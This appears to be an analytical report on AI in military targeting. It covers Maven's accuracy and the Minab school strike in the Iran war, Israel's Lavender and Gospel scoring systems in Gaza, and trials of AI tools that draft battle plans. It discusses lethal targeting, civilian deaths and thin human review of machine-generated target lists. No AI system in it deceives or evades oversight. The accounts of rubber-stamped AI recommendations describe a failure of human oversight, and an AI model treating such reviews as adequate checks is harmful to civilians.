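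In the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley told DefenseTalks, an industry conference, that Maven helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials also credit the system with identifying the highest-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. But the number of strikes depends on the available aircraft and missiles as well as on software. Planners had also prepared target lists beforehand, so the first-day figure doesn't show that staff found and examined 1,000 targets in one day. Nor do these totals distinguish strikes on the right building from strikes on the wrong one.

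### How often the labels are right

Published accuracy figures are few and mostly old. A week after combat trials began in 2017, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

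Unfamiliar terrain can reduce accuracy as much as fog. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models with a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan had a rate of 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. The software can also report high confidence when its accuracy is low. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent. The general who described the test blamed the training data.

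Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and that developers quickly improved it. CSIS believes that the whole system has become far better since 2024, so the figure of 60 percent may well be out of date. Most of Iran's fixed installations were probably also easier to recognise than camouflaged vehicles in Ukraine, where automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, according to Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company.

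Outsiders can't check how much has changed. Lawfare notes that Maven has a classified budget and is exempt from freedom of information requests. The published figures also don't define "accuracy". It could mean the share of launchers the software finds or the share of its labels that are correct, and a system can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

### Why most alarms can be false

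Suppose software examines 1,000,000 objects in satellite pictures. Of these, 1,000 are missile launchers, and the rest are lorries, fuel tankers, farm machinery and so on. The software detects 95 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the other objects.

True flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

False flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Precision: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9 percent

About ten of every eleven flags are wrong, even though the software labels 99 percent of all objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would label 99.9 percent correctly.

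The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of launchers among all the objects. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *d*. Detecting every launcher would raise precision only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, whereas halving false alarms would raise it to 16 percent. A system that works well where launchers are common, such as on a parade ground, may therefore be nearly useless on its own when searching a whole country.

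Further checks can rescue it. Suppose that a radar examines each flagged object and confirms 90 percent of the launchers but only 5 percent of the false flags. An analyst then looks at whatever is left, accepting 95 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the false flags. (These rates, like the others in the example, are invented.)

| Checks | Launchers flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
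| Vision software alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Software and analyst | 903 | 999 | 47% |
| Software and radar | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Software, radar and analyst | 812 | 50 | 94% |
| Software and a radar that confirms half of the false flags | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

With all the checks in place, 94 percent of the flags are correct, but the system misses 188 launchers. About 50 of the flagged objects are not launchers, which is a serious number if each is a lorry with a driver. The radar check also makes the analyst's job feasible. At a minute per flag, reviewing 10,940 flags would take 182 hours, but reviewing the 1,355 that remain after the radar check takes 23.

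The last row of the table shows how much the value of a second sensor depends on its errors being independent of the first's. A long lorry with a crane may look like a launcher on both camera and radar. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it adds little, even though the screen will show two sources in agreement.

When software writes an intelligence report from its own detections, the report can hide all this. In March 2026 Palantir described loading drone detections into an AI agent, which then produced insights and recommendations. Suppose such an agent receives 100 unchecked flags from the example and writes that about 100 launchers have gathered near a river. Only nine are launchers, and the apparent gathering may be a harvest. Someone looking at the yellow boxes could at least have checked the pictures, but the agent's sentence includes neither the pictures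 nor the precision. A machine-written report should include the number of detections that a person or a second sensor has confirmed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to about 180, most of them children. The school, which had its own website, was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite pictures analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separated the two by 2016.

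The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days later, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. The public knows about the Pentagon's investigation only through officials who spoke anonymously, mainly to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* sets out their account.

These officials traced the error to an intelligence database that still listed the site as military, although the site had changed years earlier. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019, but the note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command then took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a source familiar with the preliminary findings cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

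Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site and remained highly confident that it was military. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the target. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not cross-checked the site with Israel's forces either.

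Three sources gave CNN a more damning account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if reviewers were so sure of the record that they treated a warning about its age as a formality, but only the full findings could settle the matter.

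Investigators considered whether AI or other data software was to blame. No public evidence suggests that a vision model mistook a school for a base. The site was already in the records, so nobody needed software to find it. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were at fault, not AI. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, also suspects that the strike was aimed at given coordinates.

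Software may still have contributed less directly. Officials say in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. If both are right, Maven worked as designed, but staff relied on it for a check it was not designed to perform.

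The human reviews seem to have failed in the same way as the radar in the last row of the table. Several specialists examined the target, but they all started from the same record and believed it, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers would have been. A simple independent check, such as a search for the school's name, would have found its website, but somebody would first have needed a reason to search.

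It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed or ranked the school, whether a language model handled it, or who decided to bypass the warnings. In July, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning, and requested answers by 14 August. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though its finding does not bind any court. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The report had still not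 appeared a month after the elections.

### What happens to the time saved

CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the interface lets people task the system and validate its labels. This shows that people can check the labels, but not how carefully they do so when 1,000 targets are waiting.

Cukor offers a better argument. Before Maven, he says, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, his figures mean that a target requiring 100 minutes of work got three minutes of analysis. If software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven, an analyst can spend 93 minutes analysing one target, or process ten targets in the same 100 minutes and analyse each for three. So Maven makes more rigour possible, but commanders decide whether to use the saved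 time for rigour or for volume, and a tenfold rise in targets struck suggests that they chose volume.

Even that choice would keep the old standard of analysis only if the rest of the system stayed the same. In the Minab case, most of the staff who might have questioned the target had gone. People in the programme told Manson that they can control its errors rather well, but Manson told NPR (2026) that this claim "needs to be continually tested". The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

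Slower methods might not have saved the school. The record was wrong long before the war, and a larger staff with paper maps might have believed it too. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that they want more automation for this reason, such as a routine comparison of every target with public sites like Google Maps. This seems right, provided that a mismatch stops the target from going forward until a named person has resolved it. If CNN's sources are correct, officials already had warnings and went ahead anyway.

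### Who runs Maven

From 2022 the NGA produced Maven's vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which also runs GenAI.mil, paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In a March 2026 memo, Feinberg ordered that oversight of the Smart System move to that office within 30 days. He wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". A former senior defence official doubted that such a hurried transition would leave the system secure. Probasco also called the timetable aggressive, though she thinks Maven is growing because people like it.

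In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, and the office became the Super Intelligence Office, still under Stanley. Its redesigned website names only him and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on 24 November that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's programme director, according to an anonymous source. Pentagon spokespeople declined to say who held the post.

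## Recommending people and buildings as targets: Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military has used Lavender and the Gospel to find targets in the Gaza Strip. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Both systems are advisory, since people approve the strikes. Maven's vision models look for objects such as missile launchers, whose shape a camera can record, whereas Lavender has to infer membership of an armed group from a person's phone, contacts and movements.

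Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military disputes much of what they told him.

### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

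The Gospel's proposed targets include military sites, tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants, according to media reports reviewed by Human Rights Watch (2024). Current and former intelligence analysts told reporters that the targets also include "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. In June 2024 the military said that the Gospel combines intelligence and directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups. It said analysts must then investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval.

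Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates that this would be a 72,900 percent increase if the daily rate had held all year, though nobody claims it did. The article also notes that these figures count proposed targets, and that strikes may not have risen as much.

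By 10 November 2023 the military had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. That was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). A month later the count had passed 22,000. The military said it was using AI to select many of these targets and that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The totals do not show how many targets the Gospel proposed.

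### Scoring people from known examples

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method used when developers have confirmed examples of what they want to find but no confirmed examples of anything else.

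1. Analysts supply data on people they already believe to be militants. These are the positive examples.
2. Everybody else is unlabelled. Most are civilians, but some are militants whom the analysts have not identified.
3. The software looks for features that are more common among the known militants than in the rest of the population.
4. It scores each person by how closely their features resemble those of the known militants. Abraham's sources say that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.
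5. Officers choose a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

In a standard version of the method, the software first estimates *r*, the probability that a person with given features is already on the analysts' list. If the analysts know a fraction *c* of all militants, then

probability of being a militant = *r* ÷ *c*.

If they know one militant in five and *r* is 10 percent, the answer is 50 percent. The formula holds only if the known militants are a random sample of all militants, which they probably were not in Gaza. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war, so the examples may have come disproportionately from higher ranks. It is not public whether Lavender uses this formula, but any method that learns from known examples is less reliable if they are unrepresentative.

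The features can mislead too. In a 2021 book on military AI, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, described a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many civilians in a bombed city lose their phones and move repeatedly.

One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on rescue workers as examples of militants will tend to give other rescue workers high scores, so it may list many civilians even when it works as designed.

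### Why the cut-off matters

A score does not put anyone on a list until somebody chooses a cut-off. Suppose that a town has 100,000 inhabitants, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and that the software scores them all. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Cut-off | People listed | Fighters | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
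| 70 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 36% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 doubles the list but multiplies the number of wrongly listed people by six. Half of the added people are not fighters, although 70 percent of the people on the whole list still are. This is due to the base rate, as in the Maven example. Checking the list at 90 would provide no information about the people added at 80.

The officers' account suggests that this happened with Lavender. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. At times the looser definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence personnel. In his 2023 lecture the head of AI at Unit 8200 also said that his team ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions.

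### The officers' claims and the military's reply

The Guardian printed the military's full statement replying to the investigation in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). All the claims in the middle column below are based on unnamed sources.

| Subject | Abraham's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people and marks them as targets | A database that cross-references intelligence for analysts |
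| People listed | As many as 37,000 | No list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
| Accuracy | About 90 percent in a sample of several hundred | No figure |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, with no duty to examine the raw intelligence | Analysts must independently verify each target |
| Civilian deaths accepted | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior operative, according to two officers | An individual assessment for each strike |

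The statement also denies that the military uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the lecture at Unit 8200, which described that kind of tool and whose slides +972 obtained. The lecture is evidence for a scoring tool that does not depend on unnamed officers, but the evidence of how the military used the tool after October 2023 comes mostly from them. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can verify them fully unless the military opens its systems to inspection. It nevertheless judges that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

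Part of the disagreement may arise because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Analysts could have been required in writing to verify each target and still have approved targets in seconds. But the accounts also conflict over the orders. The sources say that about two weeks into the war, after the sample had shown 90 percent accuracy, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without independent checks. The Conversation, citing Middle East Eye, quotes another unnamed officer as saying that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

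### What 20 seconds allows

If the officers' figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 10 percent, were there by mistake. At 20 seconds per person, reviewing the whole list would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. B. said that the list's length depended on the cut-off and that it reached 37,000 at its peak, so the share of mistakes may have been higher at that point than in the sample. The check on the sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fielding an armed wing, and a clerk may be affiliated without being a lawful target. The figure is not an estimate of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the listed people the military attacked.

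One source said that officers spent the 20 seconds mainly on checking that the target was male. An officer can also read a name and notice an obviously wrong entry in that time. If a militant gave away his old phone and Lavender listed the new owner, the check would catch the mistake if that was his wife but not if it was his brother. Even if half of the 3,700 had been women, 1,850 men would have passed the check, and probably more, because police officers and rescue workers are mostly men.

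Twenty seconds is not enough time to read the messages behind a score, establish that a man left Hamas years ago or distinguish him from a militant with the same name and nickname. Officers had little reason to try, because the army did not require them to look at the grounds for the score. One described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", although he could have removed a name from the list before a strike.

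The army seems to have had time for a longer check. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 people comes to about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts could work through in eight days. A check of that length might have revealed that somebody worked for the fire service, though it would not have restored the old procedure, in which an officer cross-checked a commander's rank, found his address and confirmed that he was at home. An officer who spoke to Abraham defended the short check on grounds of priorities more than lack of time, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error.

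### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous interviewees whom the film presents as soldiers and intelligence personnel. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) explains that the title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and that "twenty NAZA" means permission to kill up to 20 civilians in an attack on one target. One interviewee says that Lavender had an error rate of 15 percent and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to members of Hamas. Fifteen percent of that is 9,000 to 10,500 numbers. This figure cannot replace the earlier estimate of 3,700 people, because one person may have several phones and several people may share one.

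The film adds testimony, but it is not fully independent confirmation, since the same journalist worked on both and may have used some of the same sources. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the film rarely indicates what an interviewee's job was, so viewers cannot tell whether several people with direct knowledge support a given claim. It also points out that some subtitles add to what the speaker said. Where a soldier says that "Ahmad and his entire family" are in a home, the subtitle adds that they will die.

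The military first objected that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. On 1 October it published a ten-page response, which Fabian summarises in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. In it, the military insists that AI "has never independently selected targets", that no directive automatically authorised strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians, and that it never planned a strike expected to kill anything close to 500, the number one interviewee claims. Two weeks later Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA*, reported that the prime minister wanted the interviewees prosecuted. His order suggests that the government thinks at least some of them did serve, but it does not confirm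 their claims.

The military has described Lavender in somewhat more detail since 2024. It now calls Lavender a general-purpose database that helps connect data about operatives, and says the output is never the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate" it is. That qualification suggests that Lavender also draws inferences, since a database that only stored existing reports would have little need of it. The military has still not published an error rate or a record of how long reviews took.

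### Software or policy

According to the officers, people made the choices that most affected how many civilians each strike killed. After 7 October, the army designated every member of Hamas's armed wing as someone it could kill at home, a status it had previously reserved for senior commanders. It attacked homes at night, with families present, because the men were easier to find there. It often used unguided bombs on junior operatives to save scarce precision weapons. The military replies that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft systems also make unguided bombs accurate.

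An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose that 100 strikes on homes each kill the listed man and five relatives, none of them fighters, and that ten of the men were listed by mistake. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Better software that made no mistakes in the list would have prevented 60 of those deaths. A rule requiring the same 100 men to be attacked away from their families would have prevented 500, though the officers said that the men were harder to find elsewhere.

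The alleged limits of 15 or 20 civilians were maximums. Senior military officials estimate that two to three civilians died for every fighter over the whole war, according to The Times of Israel, so by their figures the typical strike killed far fewer than the limits allowed. That ratio implies around 50,000 dead civilians. Nobody has established how many of these deaths resulted from a Lavender entry.

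Other software probably made the policy deadlier. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" used phone locations to alert operators when a listed man entered a particular place, often his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, and warns that phone data cannot reliably establish who is in a house. Abraham's sources said that bombs sometimes hit a home after the man had left, and that automated estimates of how many civilians were inside were inaccurate. A limit of 20 civilian deaths offers little protection if those estimates are wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found apparent planning data in the source code of a military website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

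Lavender's main contribution was to make the policy of attacking junior operatives by name practical. The army needed thousands of names, and its old procedure was too slow to produce them. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," B. said.

Ben Daniel argues in +972 that political demand came first and AI supplied the means. He cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the military's chief, Herzi Halevi, said 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. Halevi explained that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings." If accurate, the account is good evidence of the demand, but weaker evidence for Ben Daniel's further claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, since Netanyahu was apparently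 willing to bomb without a list. Ben Daniel answers that the lists made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions, which the military's approval process could accept.

This argument and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* both place most of the responsibility on people. Commanders decided whom they could attack, where, and how many civilian deaths they would accept. Lavender greatly increased the number of attacks they could prepare under those rules. A more restrained commander could have used the same software but kept the cut-off high, forbidden strikes on homes and treated each name as a reason to investigate.

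### Whether the review was an adequate precaution

The duty of precaution requires feasible checks but sets no minimum time for them, so a 20-second review is not unlawful simply because it is short.

In its legal defence, the military cites the rule that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, whatever his rank, and says the law judges commanders by the information they had before a strike, not by its results. It also argues that the anonymous officers saw only the early intelligence stage, and that planners, legal advisers and commanders examined proposed strikes afterwards. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports that such reviews led to demands for more intelligence. On this view, the 20 seconds were one officer's part in a much longer procedure.

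That is a serious reply, but its strength depends on what the later reviewers checked. They may have reviewed the weapon, the building and the expected deaths while treating the man's identity as settled. In the Minab case, several reviewers relied on the same outdated record. A long procedure in Gaza could have had the same weakness if nobody checked the evidence behind the score.

Human Rights Watch argues that the law presumes people to be civilians, whereas a suspicion score assigned to a whole population starts from features that may have nothing to do with fighting. It also doubts that an attack relying on phone location alone satisfies the duty of precaution. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak go further and conclude that the use of Lavender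 violates humanitarian law. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, reports that some critics call Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". The Israeli military rejects outright the charge that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The lawyers disagree partly about whether a known accuracy rate for the whole list can count as verification of one person on it. B. defended the statistical approach by saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving, angry people make more errors than software, but nobody has published an error rate for officers working without Lavender. Whichever makes fewer errors, the legal question is whether a further check was feasible, and there would usually have been time for one when the target was a junior operative asleep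 at home.

If the officers' account is accurate, the review looks inadequate, because the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and did not require officers to look at the evidence that might have revealed the errors. If analysts independently verified each person, as the military maintains, the case against the review is much weaker. The October 2023 orders and the records of individual reviews could show which account is right, but the military has released neither.

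## Drafting plans for commanders: Air Force trials and tests of language models

Planning software proposes what a whole force should do, including which units move where, in what order and with what support, whereas Lavender and the Gospel proposed individual people and buildings to attack. A staff may not have time to draft and compare several courses of action by hand. Software that drafts them is advisory, since the commander still chooses. The US Air Force has been trying out such tools in Las Vegas since 2025. Separately, researchers have examined which targets language models choose in simulated wars.

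### From an order to a ranked list

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out how software could do the whole job of drafting a plan. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at the country's defence research agency. Their example is a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, that must take Hill 500 and secure Route 1. In outline, the work has five parts.

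1. Encode the situation. A language model reads the order from the higher headquarters and extracts the task, its purpose and any further tasks that it implies, such as securing the road to the hill. Other programs build a map from terrain and weather data. They place enemy units where enemy doctrine would put them (artillery behind high ground, for instance) and correct the picture as sightings come in. The map shows sighted units in solid lines and guessed ones in dashed lines.
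2. Generate options. Ridges run across the battalion's path, which favours the defenders, while Route 1 runs in the direction of the attack. The enemy has two companies and a platoon forward, and most of another company behind them. The software combines usable routes, enemy positions and the battalion's own units into candidate plans.
3. Check constraints. A plan drops out if, say, it needs more fuel than the battalion has or sends two companies down one track at the same moment. Park and colleagues give this no step of its own. They do require simulated units to stay inside their assigned areas and to move as platoons.
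4. Score. A simulation plays each plan against the enemy's most likely one. It estimates the chance of success and the losses, and how reliable those estimates are.
5. Present a few. The commander sees a recommended plan beside its rivals, with an explanation of the phases in which each gains or loses an advantage.

Park and colleagues propose this but leave testing to future work. They claim that, with good data on routes and forces, current AI can already generate "all possible" courses of action. In a narrow sense, a computer can do this easily. If each of three companies can take one of four routes at one of six starting times, it can quickly list all 24³ = 13,824 combinations. But most are trivial variants of one another, and the list omits any option missing from the map or the menu of actions.

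The scoring step has a more serious weakness, because a plan that beats the enemy's most likely move may do badly against any other. Suppose that the enemy has a 60 percent chance of defending the hill and a 40 percent chance of ambushing the road instead. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Success if the enemy defends the hill | Success if the enemy ambushes the road | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
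| Drive up Route 1 | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Infiltrate along the ridges | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Simulating only the most likely enemy plan favors the road, although the ridges are the better choice overall. The design estimates how likely and how dangerous several enemy plans are, so its builders could weight the scores in this way, but the 60 percent would still be a guess about what an opponent intends.

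### Search, simulation and a written draft

A search program is a form of classical optimisation, which armed forces have long used to schedule transport. It suits planning because it rejects any plan that breaks a coded rule before the commander sees it. Its plans will still be unreliable if they use outdated figures, such as the old capacity of a damaged bridge.

A language model can turn a commander's intent, stated in ordinary sentences, into something that looks like a finished order. It can also take a correction such as "keep the reserve further back" without reprogramming. But the order may depend on fuel the unit lacks or guns that are out of range.

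The two methods combine well. A language model can turn the order into goals and constraints, a search program can find plans that satisfy them, a simulation can score the plans, and the language model can explain the result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a similar American project, Thunderforge. A team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft is to combine language models with simulations and automated wargames, first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. A senior Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI will transform wargames, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026).

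### The trials in Las Vegas

The best-known figures on machine planning come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials. Software teams write tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares crews working with and without the tools. The Air Force has not named the companies, and its releases do not explain how each tool works, so readers can't tell from the results whether search or language models plan better.

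*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first trial. Four company teams and one military team built tools for American and Canadian crews, who had to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable against something on the battlefield. Each crew worked first unaided, then with the software on similar scenarios. With the software, decisions took a seventh of the time and there were three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Since the unaided run came first, practice may account for part of the gain.

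The second trial, in July 2025, tested tools for choosing the best weapon system for an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools of six companies and one military team answered in under ten seconds. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, said the tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes.

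Claims about speed based on those figures vary. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per option and gets a 400-fold gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, puts the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He may have been including the time crews spent on the recommendations, although he referred only to the machines.

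In the third trial, in September 2025, British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians, and the task expanded to drafting a whole tactical plan. For example, a bomber might approach from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced such plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

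| Trial | Task | People alone | Software | Quality of the software's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identify possible and permitted actions | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Errors on par with people's; about 70% valid for one tool |
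| DASH 3, September 2025 | Assemble a tactical plan | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

### Why the plans seemed to improve

After the second trial, Claude warned that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor although the target is under cloud. The official release on the same trial described the software as being as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, because people also make mistakes. If half of their plans fail in a hard scenario, equally accurate software would also fail about half the time.

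The jump from there to 97 percent has several possible causes besides better software. One is that 97 percent is the score of the best of seven tools, and the top score in a group tends to overstate that tool's true rate. The Air Force has not published the other six scores. If all seven tools had a true rate of 85 percent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 percent by chance alone.

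Preparation also contributed to the result. Every participant, human or machine, started with about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the winning company had standardised this material beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts. A wartime headquarters may not have anyone free to do that.

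Henley notes that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields manually. A tool could therefore have done well in September even if it still failed to account for clouds, the fault in Claude's example.

The human score of 48 percent needs equally careful interpretation. The Air Force deliberately stressed the crews by giving them an hour for problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, which few of them had trained for, and by having them work on unfamiliar unclassified systems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot parts of the briefing under pressure, whereas, as Ohlund says, "the computer does not forget". That is an advantage in a crisis with unfamiliar forces, but it does not show that the software would beat an experienced staff at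 its routine work.

### Who judged the plans

It is unclear from public accounts of the Air Force's third trial who judged the plans, how many they saw, what made a plan viable, or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they knew, their expectations could have raised or lowered their marks. A neat machine-written plan might also look more complete than one that a tired crew scribbled in 19 minutes.

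The Air Force has good reasons to keep some of this private, and its judges probably know more about air operations than any outside panel. But because the Air Force runs the programme and wants it to succeed, a blind assessment with published criteria would be much stronger evidence.

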